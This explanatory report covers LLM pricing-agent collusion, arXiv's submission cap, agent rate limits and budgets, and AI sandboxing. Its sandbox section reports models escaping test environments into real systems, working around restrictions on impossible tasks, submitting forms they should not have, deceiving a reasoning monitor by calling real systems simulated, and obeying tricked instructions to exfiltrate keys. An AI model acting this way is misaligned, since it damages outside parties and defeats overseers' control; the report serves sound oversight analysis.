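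The damages in this experiment were too low to make all collusion unprofitable, since two firms charging $1.65 still earn more than they would at $1.47. Yet the agents settled at $1.51. They did not know the formula and saw only their reduced profits, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they suspected a regulator. They may not have discovered that $1.65 paid better. More capable agents might discover it, so a penalty that works on today's models could have to be larger for later ones.

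The ranking of the remedies is tentative. With seven runs per prompt and one model, chance could explain some of the gaps between remedies. The study's statistical tests compare the two prompts under each remedy, not the remedies with each other. A real regulator would also have to estimate the competitive price, which the simulation calculates exactly.

### More sellers and less similar ones

The extra seller in the last experiment was a simple program that picked a random price between $1.43 and $1.52 every round and did not try to undercut anyone. With the cautious prompt, the two language-model sellers still lowered their average price by 40 cents. The competitive benchmark, which is lower with three sellers than with two, fell by only 8 cents. The extra seller also seems to have disrupted the agents' habit of following each other's prices. With the cautious prompt, they no longer responded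 measurably to each other's last price, and mentions of price wars in their notes fell from about 38 per run to 11.

Adding a new seller is an attractive remedy because it removes no options from the existing sellers, but it requires a firm willing to enter. By the demand formula, the new firm would earn about $10 a round at these prices, before fixed costs. A regulator might have to subsidise it to stay in the market.

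Adding another seller doesn't always lower prices. Keppo and colleagues tested groups of two to five agents running a version of DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers settled at $1.80 on average and three at $2.00, the price a monopolist owning all three would charge. Four settled at $1.63 after 542 rounds. Five still hadn't settled after 1,000 rounds, when the lowest price among them averaged $1.51.

The study puts the five-seller price only 3% above the competitive level, but it uses the two-seller benchmark of $1.47 for every market. The same demand formula gives a benchmark of $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Prices were therefore about 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive level, respectively. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, as economists would expect, but five sellers still did not compete fully.

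Some differences between the agents also lowered prices. Prices were 22% above the benchmark with two patient agents, 10% above when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and 7% above when one had no access to its rival's prices. When a language model was paired with an older trial-and-error learning program, prices were 2% to 8% above the benchmark and never stabilized. This fits the German finding that pricing software raised petrol margins only where both local rivals used it. A gap in ability, however, had little effect. When a large model faced a smaller one, the large model led, the small one followed, and prices stayed 21% above the benchmark.

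Limited information matters because a seller can't punish a price cut that it doesn't notice. In the model by Keppo and colleagues, collusion lasts only if a dollar in the next round is worth at least

D ÷ (D + ρL)

dollars today to each seller, where D is the one-time gain from a cut, L is the loss per round from a price war, and ρ is the chance that the rival notices. With a gain of $7 and a loss of $12, the threshold is 37 cents if the rival notices every cut and 70 cents if it notices a quarter of them. Less patient sellers would then start cutting prices.

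Hiding prices from sellers is a limited remedy. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw its rival's prices with one that did not. The informed agent set a high price, the other learned to stay just below it, and the informed agent occasionally cut its price to win back customers. Prices fluctuated widely, but both sellers could stay above cost.

### No test of an enforced price cap

None of these experiments compares an enforced price cap with a penalty. The agents in the pricing market receive a maximum price, but only as part of the setup, and Garra does not vary it to test caps as a remedy. So we don't know whether language-model sellers would treat a cap as a target, as American card issuers apparently did, or compete below it.

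In theory, a cap of $1.65 would have much the same effect as the damages, since $1.65 is about the most profitable price for two colluding firms under the formula. The cap would be easier to enforce because software could reject any higher price, and nobody would have to prove collusion.

These damages would be no more flexible than the cap when conditions change, although charges are often said to be. Suppose the cost of a unit rises from $1 to $1.50, which raises the competitive price to $1.90, and the regulator updates neither rule. With the cap, each firm earns $6.70 a round. With the damages, firms may charge $1.90, but the penalty would take almost all their profit, and the most each could earn is about $4.80, at a price of $1.70. Both rules depend on a good estimate of the competitive price, and if it is outdated, they punish firms that have done nothing wrong.

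### New York's ban on rent-setting software

In October 2025, New York State banned landlords from setting rents with programs that combine data from several landlords and recommend what each should charge. The best-known US supplier of such software is RealPage. Keppo and colleagues report that the company's settlement with the US Justice Department restricts the use of competitors' non-public information, and they see their experiment on hidden prices as support for that approach.

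The experiment offers only partial support because just one seller lost access to its rival's prices, and the better-informed seller undercut it. A ban on pooled data applies to all landlords alike, and they can all still read advertised rents. The language models in the pricing experiments needed only to see each other's prices to keep their own above the benchmark. If landlords replaced shared software with separate AI agents that watch public listings, some of the coordination could return in a form that is harder to prohibit.

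The ban may also cost landlords rent. Rental data shows them what competitors charge, but it also helps them judge what tenants will pay. A landlord without this data may ask too much and leave a flat empty for an extra month.

Nobody appears to have measured the law's effect on rents yet. The law came into force in December 2025, and many leases run for a year, so a large share of tenants would not have signed a new lease until well into 2026. A study could compare buildings that used the software before the ban with similar buildings that did not, but it would probably understate any fall in rents because the two groups compete for the same tenants, as San Francisco's old and new buildings did.

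## Rate limits: arXiv's submission cap and budgets for AI agents

In October 2026 arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, imposed a new rate limit on researchers' submissions. Submissions still rose in the first month of the limit. Software services similarly limit the programs that call them, and people who run AI agents also cap the time, money or computing an agent may use on a task. In software, a rate limit can delay an agent even when it uses only a small part of its allowance.

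### Two papers a month

Volunteer moderators check submissions before arXiv posts them. To explain the cap, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that submissions doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to nearly 9,000 support tickets. Before AI, people could only write independent papers so fast, and moderators restrained the few who went well beyond that practical limit. AI tools have raised the limit, though nobody yet knows by how much.

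Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month across all subjects, with no more than three active at once. The second limit had applied since 2024, according to theHigherGeometer (2026). Boboris calls the policy a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

arXiv had already tried narrower measures. Gault (2026) reports that it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025, began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one in January, and announced in May that it would ban people who submitted careless AI-written work for a year. In a statement that Gault quotes, Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed "a relatively small proportion of authors" for taking up too much of the moderators' time. Good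 papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so a researcher can co-author ten papers in a month if other people submit at least eight of them. Revised versions have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version. Papers do not count toward the cap if the author deletes them before arXiv announces them, or if moderators are still holding them from the month before.

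Rejected papers count toward the cap because moderators have to read them too. This gives prolific authors a reason to submit doubtful papers last. If someone has two good papers and a doubtful one, submitting the doubtful one first may delay a good one by a month. Someone who writes one paper a month doesn't face this risk. Avasthi (2026) supports preprints but opposes the cap, arguing that authors will hold back unusual work to avoid losing a slot to a moderator's mistake.

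### Why the total can still rise

Under the cap, arXiv can receive at most two papers a month from each submitter, but nothing limits the number of submitters. Suppose that in one month 20,000 people would submit one paper each and 500 people would submit ten each, for a total of 25,000. If the 500 submit only two each, the total falls to 21,000. But if each of them has four co-authors who were not planning to submit anything, the five can submit two papers each, and the total stays at 25,000. If AI tools also help another 1,000 people finish and submit one paper each, the total rises to 26,000 without anyone breaking the rule.

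The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around the cap in this way. According to Avasthi, arXiv's guidance advises co-authors to coordinate who submits. The same approach would work equally well for a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale. arXiv could close this gap by counting each paper against every author's limit, but then a student could be unable to post their only paper because a professor who co-wrote it had already reached the limit.

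arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September. October had one more day but the same number of weekdays, so the calendar explains little of the rise. Growth at the average rate of the previous two years, about 2.8% a month, would have produced roughly 41,500 submissions. The October total therefore shows no sign of a fall, but submissions vary with the seasons and conference deadlines, and the total might have been higher without the cap.

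One month is too short a time to judge the policy. As with Germany's noon rule, the cap began for everyone on the same day, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. arXiv could learn more from its own records. If heavy submitters had handed papers to co-authors, they would have submitted fewer papers themselves but remained authors on as many as before. If they had mostly given up, both their submissions and the number of papers listing them as authors would have dropped. It would also help to compare subjects that had many heavy submitters before the cap with subjects that had few.

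The cap is meant to share out the moderators' time, so total submissions may be the wrong measure of its success. September's submissions led to about 22 support tickets per 100 papers. If the cap kept out the most troublesome papers while ordinary authors sent more, submissions could rise while the moderators' work fell. The number of tickets and the time a sound paper waits would be better measures.

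It is also unclear how many papers have moved to other servers. An author who posts a third paper elsewhere loses some of arXiv's readers, and another group of volunteers has to check it. Some of those servers are also under strain. One for the social sciences paused new papers on AI topics for 90 days in response to record submissions.

### Who has to wait

Avasthi's examples are a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters, and anyone with a conference deadline. The laboratory is the least convincing example, since it probably has several members who can each submit a paper. The student is a stronger one. Thesis chapters often have no co-author who could submit them, so a student with five finished chapters needs three calendar months to post them all. Independent researchers and mathematicians who work alone are in the same position. The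 cap therefore restricts productive people who work alone more than it restricts those who produce the most papers.

For most authors who reach the cap, the harm is delay. A third paper ready on 2 October has to wait until 1 November. That may not matter for a long-term project, but it can matter a great deal if two groups are racing to the same result and the arXiv date decides who gets the credit. An author who expects this would keep a slot free for urgent work and submit routine papers later than necessary. As with any equal cap, much of the unused allowance belongs to people who have nothing to submit.

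arXiv also penalizes bad papers directly. Under its suspension rule, people who submit unchecked output from a language model risk losing access for a year (CERN Courier, 2026). The evidence must be "incontrovertible", such as a citation to a paper that does not exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. This standard protects honest authors but misses much of what the moderators complain about. An author can divide one modest study into six thin papers, each with genuine references, without risking suspension. The submission cap slows that author down without anyone having to prove anything. It also limits how many papers a careless author can send before someone finds the evidence.

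### How a rate limit on software works

arXiv's calendar month has a weakness that programmers know well. A person could send two papers on the last day of October and two on the first day of November, which makes four in two days. The limit of three active papers prevents this only if the first ones are still waiting.

Many software services avoid such jumps by giving each user a reserve of calls that refills at a steady rate. A call is one request from a program to a service, such as a search or a question to a language model. If the reserve holds at most 10 calls and gains one per second, a user can make at most 10 + *t* calls in any *t* seconds.

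An agent that is comparing hotels might need 30 searches at once and then nothing for ten minutes while its owner reads the results. The first 10 searches go through immediately and the other 20 go through one per second, so the average wait is seven seconds. If the agent needs every result before it can rank the hotels, its owner waits 20 seconds. Yet over the whole period the agent makes only 30 calls, which is 5% of the 600 or so that a rate of one per second would allow.

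A reserve of 30 calls would remove the wait without changing the long-run rate. But if 1,000 agents started at the same moment, the service could receive 30,000 calls at once instead of 10,000. The right reserve size depends on how likely the agents are to act at the same time, which is hard to predict when many of them run the same model and react to the same news.

### Retries and extra accounts

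Some services put extra calls in a queue, while others refuse them and leave the program to try again. These retries can make an overload worse. Suppose a server can handle 200 calls a second and 1,000 programs each make one call at the same moment. The server refuses 800. If all 800 try again a second later, it refuses 600, and so on. Every program gets an answer by the fifth round, but the server has received 3,000 calls to answer 1,000.

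Programmers usually deal with this by making each program wait for a random time, and for longer after each refusal. If the 800 refused programs spread their second attempt over the next ten seconds, about 80 arrive each second and the server can answer nearly all of them, so it receives about 1,800 calls in total. However, some programs wait ten seconds, while none waits more than four with the crude method.

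An agent can also retry more than its owner realises. If the agent makes up to three attempts at a task and the software underneath makes up to three attempts at each call, one failed search can result in nine calls.

A user who keeps to a rate limit can still be refused because of other people's traffic. arXiv lets programs search its papers with one request every three seconds. In late May 2026, users complained that it was refusing requests within this limit. Maltzan (2026), in *Rate limit issue*, confirmed in early June that the service had been slow for several days and had at times limited requests too quickly. Traffic had increased, and arXiv responded by adding limits on the new traffic.

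With three accounts, the hotel agent could avoid the limit and make all 30 searches at once. This would do little harm on a quiet day, but if everyone did it, the service would face three times the load it had planned for. The service could respond by lowering the limit for each account, which would hurt users who had only one. Or it could group accounts by owner, payment card or network address. Each method would sometimes group accounts wrongly. A university may send thousands of people's requests through a few addresses, so a limit per address could make them all share one small allowance.

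### Clock time and working time

People who run agents also limit whole tasks, for example to ten minutes or a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, publishes an evaluation tool called Inspect with two kinds of time limit. A clock time limit counts all the time that passes, while a working time limit leaves out the time an agent spends waiting because of rate limits or for resources it shares with other runs.

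Suppose an agent needs eight minutes of work to solve a problem and spends another three waiting for a busy language model to accept its calls. If a ten-minute limit counts clock time, the tool stops the agent after about seven minutes of work and records a failure. If the limit counts only working time, the agent finishes with two minutes left.

The difference matters most when testers compare models. A clock-time limit makes a model look less capable if its company's service is busier than another's. The score can also depend on how many tests run side by side, because 50 agents sharing one account use up its rate limit much sooner than five do.

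A drawback of a working-time limit is that it does not determine when a run will end. An agent stuck behind a broken service could wait all night while its owner pays for the computer it occupies. A tester can avoid this by combining a ten-minute limit on working time with, say, a two-hour limit on clock time. Clock time is also the right measure when the task has a real deadline. If an auction closes at noon, an agent that bids at 12:05 has failed, even if the delay was not its fault.

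### Budgets for agents and their helpers

*Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes giving each task a formal contract that sets its budget, deadline and success criteria. In one of the paper's four experiments, in which agents worked in repeated rounds, the contracts cut token use by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525. The typical spread between runs therefore shrank by a factor of about 23. This helps owners plan their spending, because an agent without a budget can keep revising its work for a long time.

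But a token limit reduces token use almost by definition. The efficiency loss depends on what the agent would have achieved with the missing 90%. The loss was close to zero if the agent was rewriting a finished answer, but could be large if it was checking for errors. The paper also reports a measurable trade-off between quality and resources, so at least some of the saving lowered quality.

Another experiment tested agents that hand parts of a task to helpers. The contracts require the helpers' budgets to fit inside the budget of the agent that appoints them, and the experiment found no violations. For example, an agent with 100,000 tokens might give two helpers 40,000 each and keep 20,000. If each helper instead received a new budget of 100,000, the total would grow to 300,000, and the agent could raise it further by appointing more helpers. arXiv's cap has the same problem, because every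 co-author brings a new allowance. A company can prevent this among its own agents, since it creates them all, but an archive cannot tell its submitters how many co-authors to have.

A fixed budget wastes the most when it runs out just before the agent finishes. If a report takes 100,000 tokens and the agent must stop at 90,000 with nothing usable, the owner has paid for 90% of the work and gained nothing. A budget of 10,000 would also have failed, but would have wasted much less money.

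A Microsoft design softens a hard budget limit by trying cheaper calls before it halts a run. Suppose a task has a budget of $5 and needs 14 calls, at $0.50 each for a strong model or $0.05 for a weak one. With the strong model alone, the money runs out after ten calls. An agent that switches after eight will have spent $4, and the other six calls cost only $0.30, so it finishes with $0.70 left. The danger is that the weak model does the last steps, where an agent often checks its work or takes an action it cannot undo. An owner may prefer an unfinished task to one that a weaker model completed badly, and should at least know which has happened.

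### Fees, deposits and paying to go first

arXiv could also ration its moderators' time with money, by charging a fee for each paper or by taking a deposit and returning it unless moderators reject the paper. To see how these differ, suppose a careful author has four papers ready, each with a 2% chance of rejection, and a paper mill has 20, each with a 60% chance.

| Rule | Careful author, 4 papers | Paper mill, 20 papers |
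|---|---|---|
| Two papers a month | Two papers wait until the next month | Two papers per submitter |
| Fee of $20 | $80 | $400 |
| Deposit of $50, lost on rejection | $200 in advance; $4 lost on average | $1,000 in advance; $600 lost on average |

The fee costs the careful author and the mill the same amount per paper, while the deposit costs the careful author an average of $1 per paper and the mill $30. The deposit therefore puts most of the burden on those who waste the moderators' time. It still works if the mill spreads its papers over ten submitters, because each paper needs its own deposit.

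A deposit has weaknesses too. It doesn't discourage anyone from splitting a study into six thin papers if all six are acceptable. Moderators' mistakes would cost authors money, which would probably lead to more appeals and support tickets. And an archive that kept the lost deposits would profit from rejecting papers, so it should give the money to someone else.

Either payment is unfair to poor authors. For a researcher who earns $400 a month, the $80 in fees is a fifth of a month's income, but for a well-funded laboratory it is a trivial expense. The deposit costs less on average but is harder to raise, since the researcher needs half a month's income, $200, up front even if almost all of it is returned. A mill that sells papers can pass either cost on to its customers. arXiv could exempt authors in poor countries, but mills would then have a reason to recruit submitters there. It could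 also keep two papers a month free and require a deposit only from the third onward, much as Oslo's exchange gave traders a free allowance of messages. That would help the student with five chapters, but because each submitter would get free papers, it would again reward anyone who could find more submitters.

With priced priority, everyone may submit, but those who pay go first. Suppose moderators can check 100 papers a day and 110 arrive. After 30 days, 300 papers are waiting, and a new one waits three days. If submitters pay for priority on 20 papers a day, moderators check those first and have time for only 80 others, so the same 300 papers take almost four days to clear. The queue is no shorter, and people who can't pay wait longer. They could still gain if the payments bought more capacity, as they might for a company that can rent more computers. But arXiv relies on volunteers, who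 may not want to work harder because someone else has paid.

Avasthi suggests letting authors earn priority with evidence instead of money. Papers that link their claims to raw data, code and records of how AI tools were used would move quickly, and the others would wait for a closer look. This would take an honest experimenter little extra work, because the records already exist. A mathematician has no laboratory data to attach, however, so each subject would need its own standard. The method also works only while such records are harder to fake than to keep, which may change as AI tools improve.

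Charging AI agents raises another problem, because the owner pays the bill but the agent decides how many calls to make. A researcher who loses a deposit will remember it, but an agent will not economise unless its owner has given it a budget, shown it the prices or trained it to avoid waste. Otherwise, a fee of one cent per search does not affect how much the agent searches until the owner reads the bill.

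## Sandboxes for AI agents

A sandbox limits what an AI agent can reach, while a rate limit caps how often it can act. Developers use sandboxes to let agents work on people's computers without constant supervision, and to test new models before release. On a user's computer, a fixed boundary can be less of a burden than asking a person to approve each action. In 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their test sandboxes after models had reached real outside systems. This paused research and made tests less realistic.

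### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox can restrict an agent's access to files, the internet, accounts and money. Each restriction limits the damage a mistake or attack can do but also rules out some useful work.

| Restriction | Damage it limits | Work it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Files: one folder only | Loss or theft of the owner's other documents | Tasks that need files stored elsewhere |
| Internet: no connection, or only approved addresses | Leaks of private data, interference with outside systems | Looking up current facts, downloading software, trying a program on a live site |
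| Accounts: no passwords or access keys | Actions in the owner's name | Sending email, updating a company database |
| Money: no means of payment, or a small budget | Expensive mistakes | Booking travel, renting extra computers |

An agent asked to rewrite an online shop's checkout page can write the code with access to one folder, but it needs an account at the payment company to find out whether a real card payment goes through. It can test the page on an imitation of the payment service, but the imitation contains only the faults that its author thought of, so the page may pass every test and still fail when the first customer tries to pay.

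The size of the loss depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks worth $10 each, of which 60 need only local files, 30 also need the internet and 10 also need an account. A sealed sandbox allows only the first 60, so the efficiency loss is $400. If a short list of approved websites is enough for 20 of the others, opening the sandbox to those sites recovers $200. This is worthwhile if the new connections add less than $200 of expected damage.

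Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar range of choices for its Claude models. On the chat website, Claude runs code in a temporary environment on the company's servers, with no access to the user's own files. Little can go wrong there, but Claude can't do much either. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's real one that can access only the folders the user has chosen. Users can let Claude only read the files in a folder, change them but not delete them, or both change and delete them.

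Isolation also caused less obvious problems. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the part that plans and talks to the user outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. Business customers also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Their administrators can retrieve records of events afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

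### Asking each time or fixing a boundary

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, needs access to a developer's machine to be of much use. At first it could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the internet. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each, which it calls approval fatigue. InfoQ (2025) reports that the company also said the requests slowed work down, because the agent had to wait for every answer.

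The company then added a sandbox. Inside it, Claude Code can read files and change those in the project's folder without asking, but it has no internet access by default. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. If a job used to produce 50 requests and each took 20 seconds of the user's time, the total falls from about 17 minutes to under three. The sandbox can save much more time when the user is away, because a single request made at the start of lunch can hold up the agent for an hour.

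An approval request takes some of the user's attention whether the action is harmless or dangerous, much as Canada's fee on order messages is the same for both kinds. Unlike the fee, a request also lets the user refuse the action. But if tired users accept almost everything, the requests still take up their attention and give them little protection. A fixed boundary requires no attention for actions inside it, so a hard limit can be less of a burden here.

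Anthropic's figures are better evidence that the sandbox saves time than that it improves safety. Users could approve 93% of requests and still be careful, since a perfectly attentive user would approve 95% if that many were harmless. A better test of attentiveness would plant some harmful requests and count how many of them users approved. The 84% figure measures the reduction in interruptions, not in harm. At a 93% approval rate, users would refuse about 70 of every 1,000 requests. If those refusals were spread evenly, the sandbox would let 84% of them, or about 59 actions, go ahead without asking. Many would be harmless, but users would lose the chance to stop mistakes such as the agent rewriting the wrong file.

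Experienced users automatically approve an agent's requests about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This may be a sensible use of attention, since they step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic doubts that this approach will keep working as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

A sandbox also protects users from harmful instructions they unknowingly give an agent. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions to send secret access keys to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. An approval request would probably not have helped, because the employee believed the task was routine and wanted it done. A sandbox that kept the keys out of reach or blocked the outgoing connection would have prevented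 the theft regardless of what anyone believed.

The best rule also depends on who approves the agent's actions. Most users of Claude Code are developers, who can read a command and judge its risk. Office workers usually can't, so Anthropic argues that they need a boundary that is always on. Asking them for approval would make them responsible for decisions they can't judge.

Software can also do the approving. Claude Code's auto mode uses a program that judges each action. Anthropic estimates that it blocks about 83% of actions in which the agent oversteps its task. A well-built boundary stops every action that crosses it, but it doesn't prevent harmful actions inside it, such as deleting the project. It can also permit more than its designers realise. An outside researcher reported that data could leave Cowork through an online service that the sandbox allowed because the agent needed it.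 The sandbox's standard components had worked, but software that Anthropic had written itself left the gap.

### Test environments that were open by mistake

A company that tests a new model's hacking ability has a stronger reason to use a sandbox, because it asks the model to attack something and often switches off the safeguards that customers' versions have. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during such tests. One outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open.

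Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This strongly supports the hard limit, since it would have worked even though the models' judgment failed. But someone has to check that the isolation is actually in place. Anthropic had to search about 141,000 test records to find the first three incidents. It didn't find the fourth, which happened in January, until August, among records that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

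According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's models escaped from their sandbox during testing in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI needed a stronger sandbox, whereas better checks on the settings would have been enough for Anthropic's partner.

Tests are especially hard to contain because companies repeat them often. If each run has a 1 in 5,000 chance of crossing the boundary, the chance of at least one crossing in 10,000 runs is about 86%. Restrictions can also make an agent more likely to attempt a crossing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises the company's partners to confirm that every exercise has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do so. An operator who blocks something essential to a task may therefore make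 an attempt more likely than one who withdraws the task.

The same document recommends that instructions state the limits as rules ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts ("You do not have internet access"). A rule still applies if the sandbox fails to block access, but a model wrongly told that it has no access has some reason to conclude that the systems it has reached are part of the exercise.

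On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one type of case, it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Models sometimes worked around restrictions when they could not finish a task within them. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

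A Korean summary of that document, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), explains that the cases it describes in detail arose in ordinary work unrelated to hacking, such as web searches and data collection. In response, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its security and monitoring were adequate. This was much broader than the problem, since it also stopped every test that had used the internet properly. Anthropic also thought that clearer statements of what each task allowed might have prevented some of the cases.

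### OpenAI's pauses and halts

OpenAI restricted its research soon after the Hugging Face incident. It reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work before allowing that work to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

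EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports a second pause, in which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after its monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the rules that now apply. The company trains models without live internet access and uses teams of its own models to test the barriers. If a research model reaches the internet anyway, the system automatically alerts staff and pauses the work.

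OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. In August, it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and they then had up to 30 more minutes to establish that a serious alert was false before they were expected to pause the work. An automatic pause leaves much less time for damage, but it also interrupts some harmless runs that a person would have cleared. The new system also stops output from research models if the halting system becomes unavailable, so a technical fault there can interrupt harmless work too.

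### Stated costs and inferred ones

The companies' own accounts confirm that these restrictions were expensive, but they don't measure most of the cost.

| Company | Costs it states | Costs one can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A pause in hacking tests, including those by outside partners; several weeks' pause in higher-risk training, with some still on hold on 31 August | Less knowledge of how models behave on the live web |
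| OpenAI | "Great cost and delays to frontier research"; the two pauses; extra computing for monitoring; slower releases | Later access to useful models for customers; sound work lost to false alarms |

OpenAI says monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers. With a fixed supply of computers, a company that monitored everything could do about 83% (1/1.2) of its previous work. A company that relied entirely on the sandbox's isolation would not need to monitor activity inside it. OpenAI no longer does so, having concluded from the July incident that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes.

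Not every delay in 2026 should be counted here. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features, but it did so in the spring, before it knew of the incidents. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety standards, which cover much more than sandboxing. Some of the time spent on the pauses also went to repairs that would have been necessary eventually.

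The restrictions may also have slowed safety research. OpenAI decided to move safety and alignment work (research on making models behave as intended) into its new environments first. This implies that some of that work had been delayed, though no one outside the company can tell how much.

The loss of realism is harder to fix than a delay. After the incidents, Anthropic rebuilt one of them as a simulation and ran several models through it. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better in a real system, or the statement might be an excuse, since Mythos 5 had also described the real internet as a simulation despite strong evidence against it. The rate in real systems could therefore be higher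 or lower than 30%, and it is hard to find out which by testing inside a sealed sandbox.

Anthropic's August guidance for hacking tests therefore allows exceptions. The default is no internet access, but the company will consider tests that need a connection if it and the partner can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its permitted scope. Those tests would rely on enforcement instead of regimentation. This carries a risk. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

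Anthropic found no case of a recent model breaking out of the company's own sandbox during an internal evaluation. It did find misconfigured settings that models had used, but none of these led to external harm. The finding is encouraging, but it relies on automated searches, and an earlier search had missed an incident.

### An economy inside a boundary

Most of these sandboxes hold one agent at a time. Tomašev and colleagues extend the idea to a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy can be designed or can emerge from many separate decisions. Its boundary can also be more or less permeable, depending on how much events inside affect the outside economy and vice versa. In an unplanned and fully permeable sandbox economy, AI agents simply take part in the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect something close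 to this unless people act to prevent it.

In one of the paper's examples, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way and is paid in a currency that only agents use, which it can spend later on something its owner cares about more. Keeping this currency separate gives everyone else's savings some protection if it collapses. But the hotel has to be paid in ordinary money, so there must be some way to exchange one currency for the other.

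The best degree of openness depends partly on how expected damage grows as an agent economy opens. Let q measure openness, from 0 (sealed) to 1 (fully open), and suppose that dealings with the outside are worth 100q and expected damage from crises that spread is 80q². The net value, 100q − 80q², is 0 for a sealed economy and 20 for a fully open one, but it peaks at about 31 when q = 0.625. Partial openness is best here because damage grows faster than value as the boundary opens. If damage instead grew linearly, as value does, the best choice would be one of the extremes, either fully open (if damage were 80q) or sealed (if it were 120q). Nobody knows which pattern a real agent economy would follow.

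Authorities could adjust how open a sandbox is by controlling how much agent currency people exchange for ordinary money. The paper also mentions using the exchange to buy a "real-world action budget", which would limit what agents can do outside the sandbox, and having people oversee the conversions. A limit on conversion could have a magnet effect, with owners rushing to convert their holdings before the exchange closes. The limit would also slow the spread of losses, but owners would still hold a currency that had lost its value.

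No single company can set the boundary, because its openness depends on many people's choices. Suppose ten platforms host trading agents. Each platform that opens its boundary earns $5 million from outside business but adds $1 million of expected crisis losses to every one of the ten. Opening therefore gains a platform $4 million, whatever the others do, so all ten open. Each then earns $5 million but has expected losses of $10 million. A rule that kept them closed would leave every platform $5 million better off, but traders could escape it by moving to an eleventh platform that the rule did not cover.

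Tomašev and colleagues suggest that testing requirements may differ by sector. Agents for high-risk work might first have to prove themselves in a sealed environment, while agents for low-risk work might not. Such testing would face the realism problem that Anthropic encountered, since good conduct in a sealed market may not predict conduct in an open one.

### Graduated permissions and liability

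Graduated permissions are a compromise between a sealed sandbox and free access. An agent might start with permission to read a database, then be allowed to add entries, and later to change them. Each step is still a hard limit, but where it is set depends on the task or the agent's record. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the owner could open the internet for the 30 tasks that need it and keep the other connections closed. The benefit has to outweigh the work of sorting the tasks and changing the permissions, and mistakes in either can give an agent access it shouldn't have.

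OpenAI applies a similar idea to whole models. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. It gains access to the internet and company systems when employees start using it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also need structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI accepts that such rigour is hard to achieve for AI.

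Rules of this kind allow more useful work than a fixed limit, but they depend on someone judging the evidence correctly. Anthropic's tests showed that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. If agents earn permissions through good behaviour, a capable agent also has a reason to behave well only until it gets the access it wants.

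Under liability, the developer would choose the boundary and pay for any harm. Suppose better isolation costs $1 million a year and reduces expected harm to other people from $5 million to $0.5 million. A developer that pays for all the harm will choose better isolation because it reduces expected compensation by $4.5 million. If victims can identify and prove the cause in only one case out of ten, the reduction is $450,000 and the developer will not pay for better isolation. It will do so only if victims win compensation for at least 22% of the harm (1 ÷ 4.5). That may be hard to achieve when even the developer can take seven months to discover an incident.

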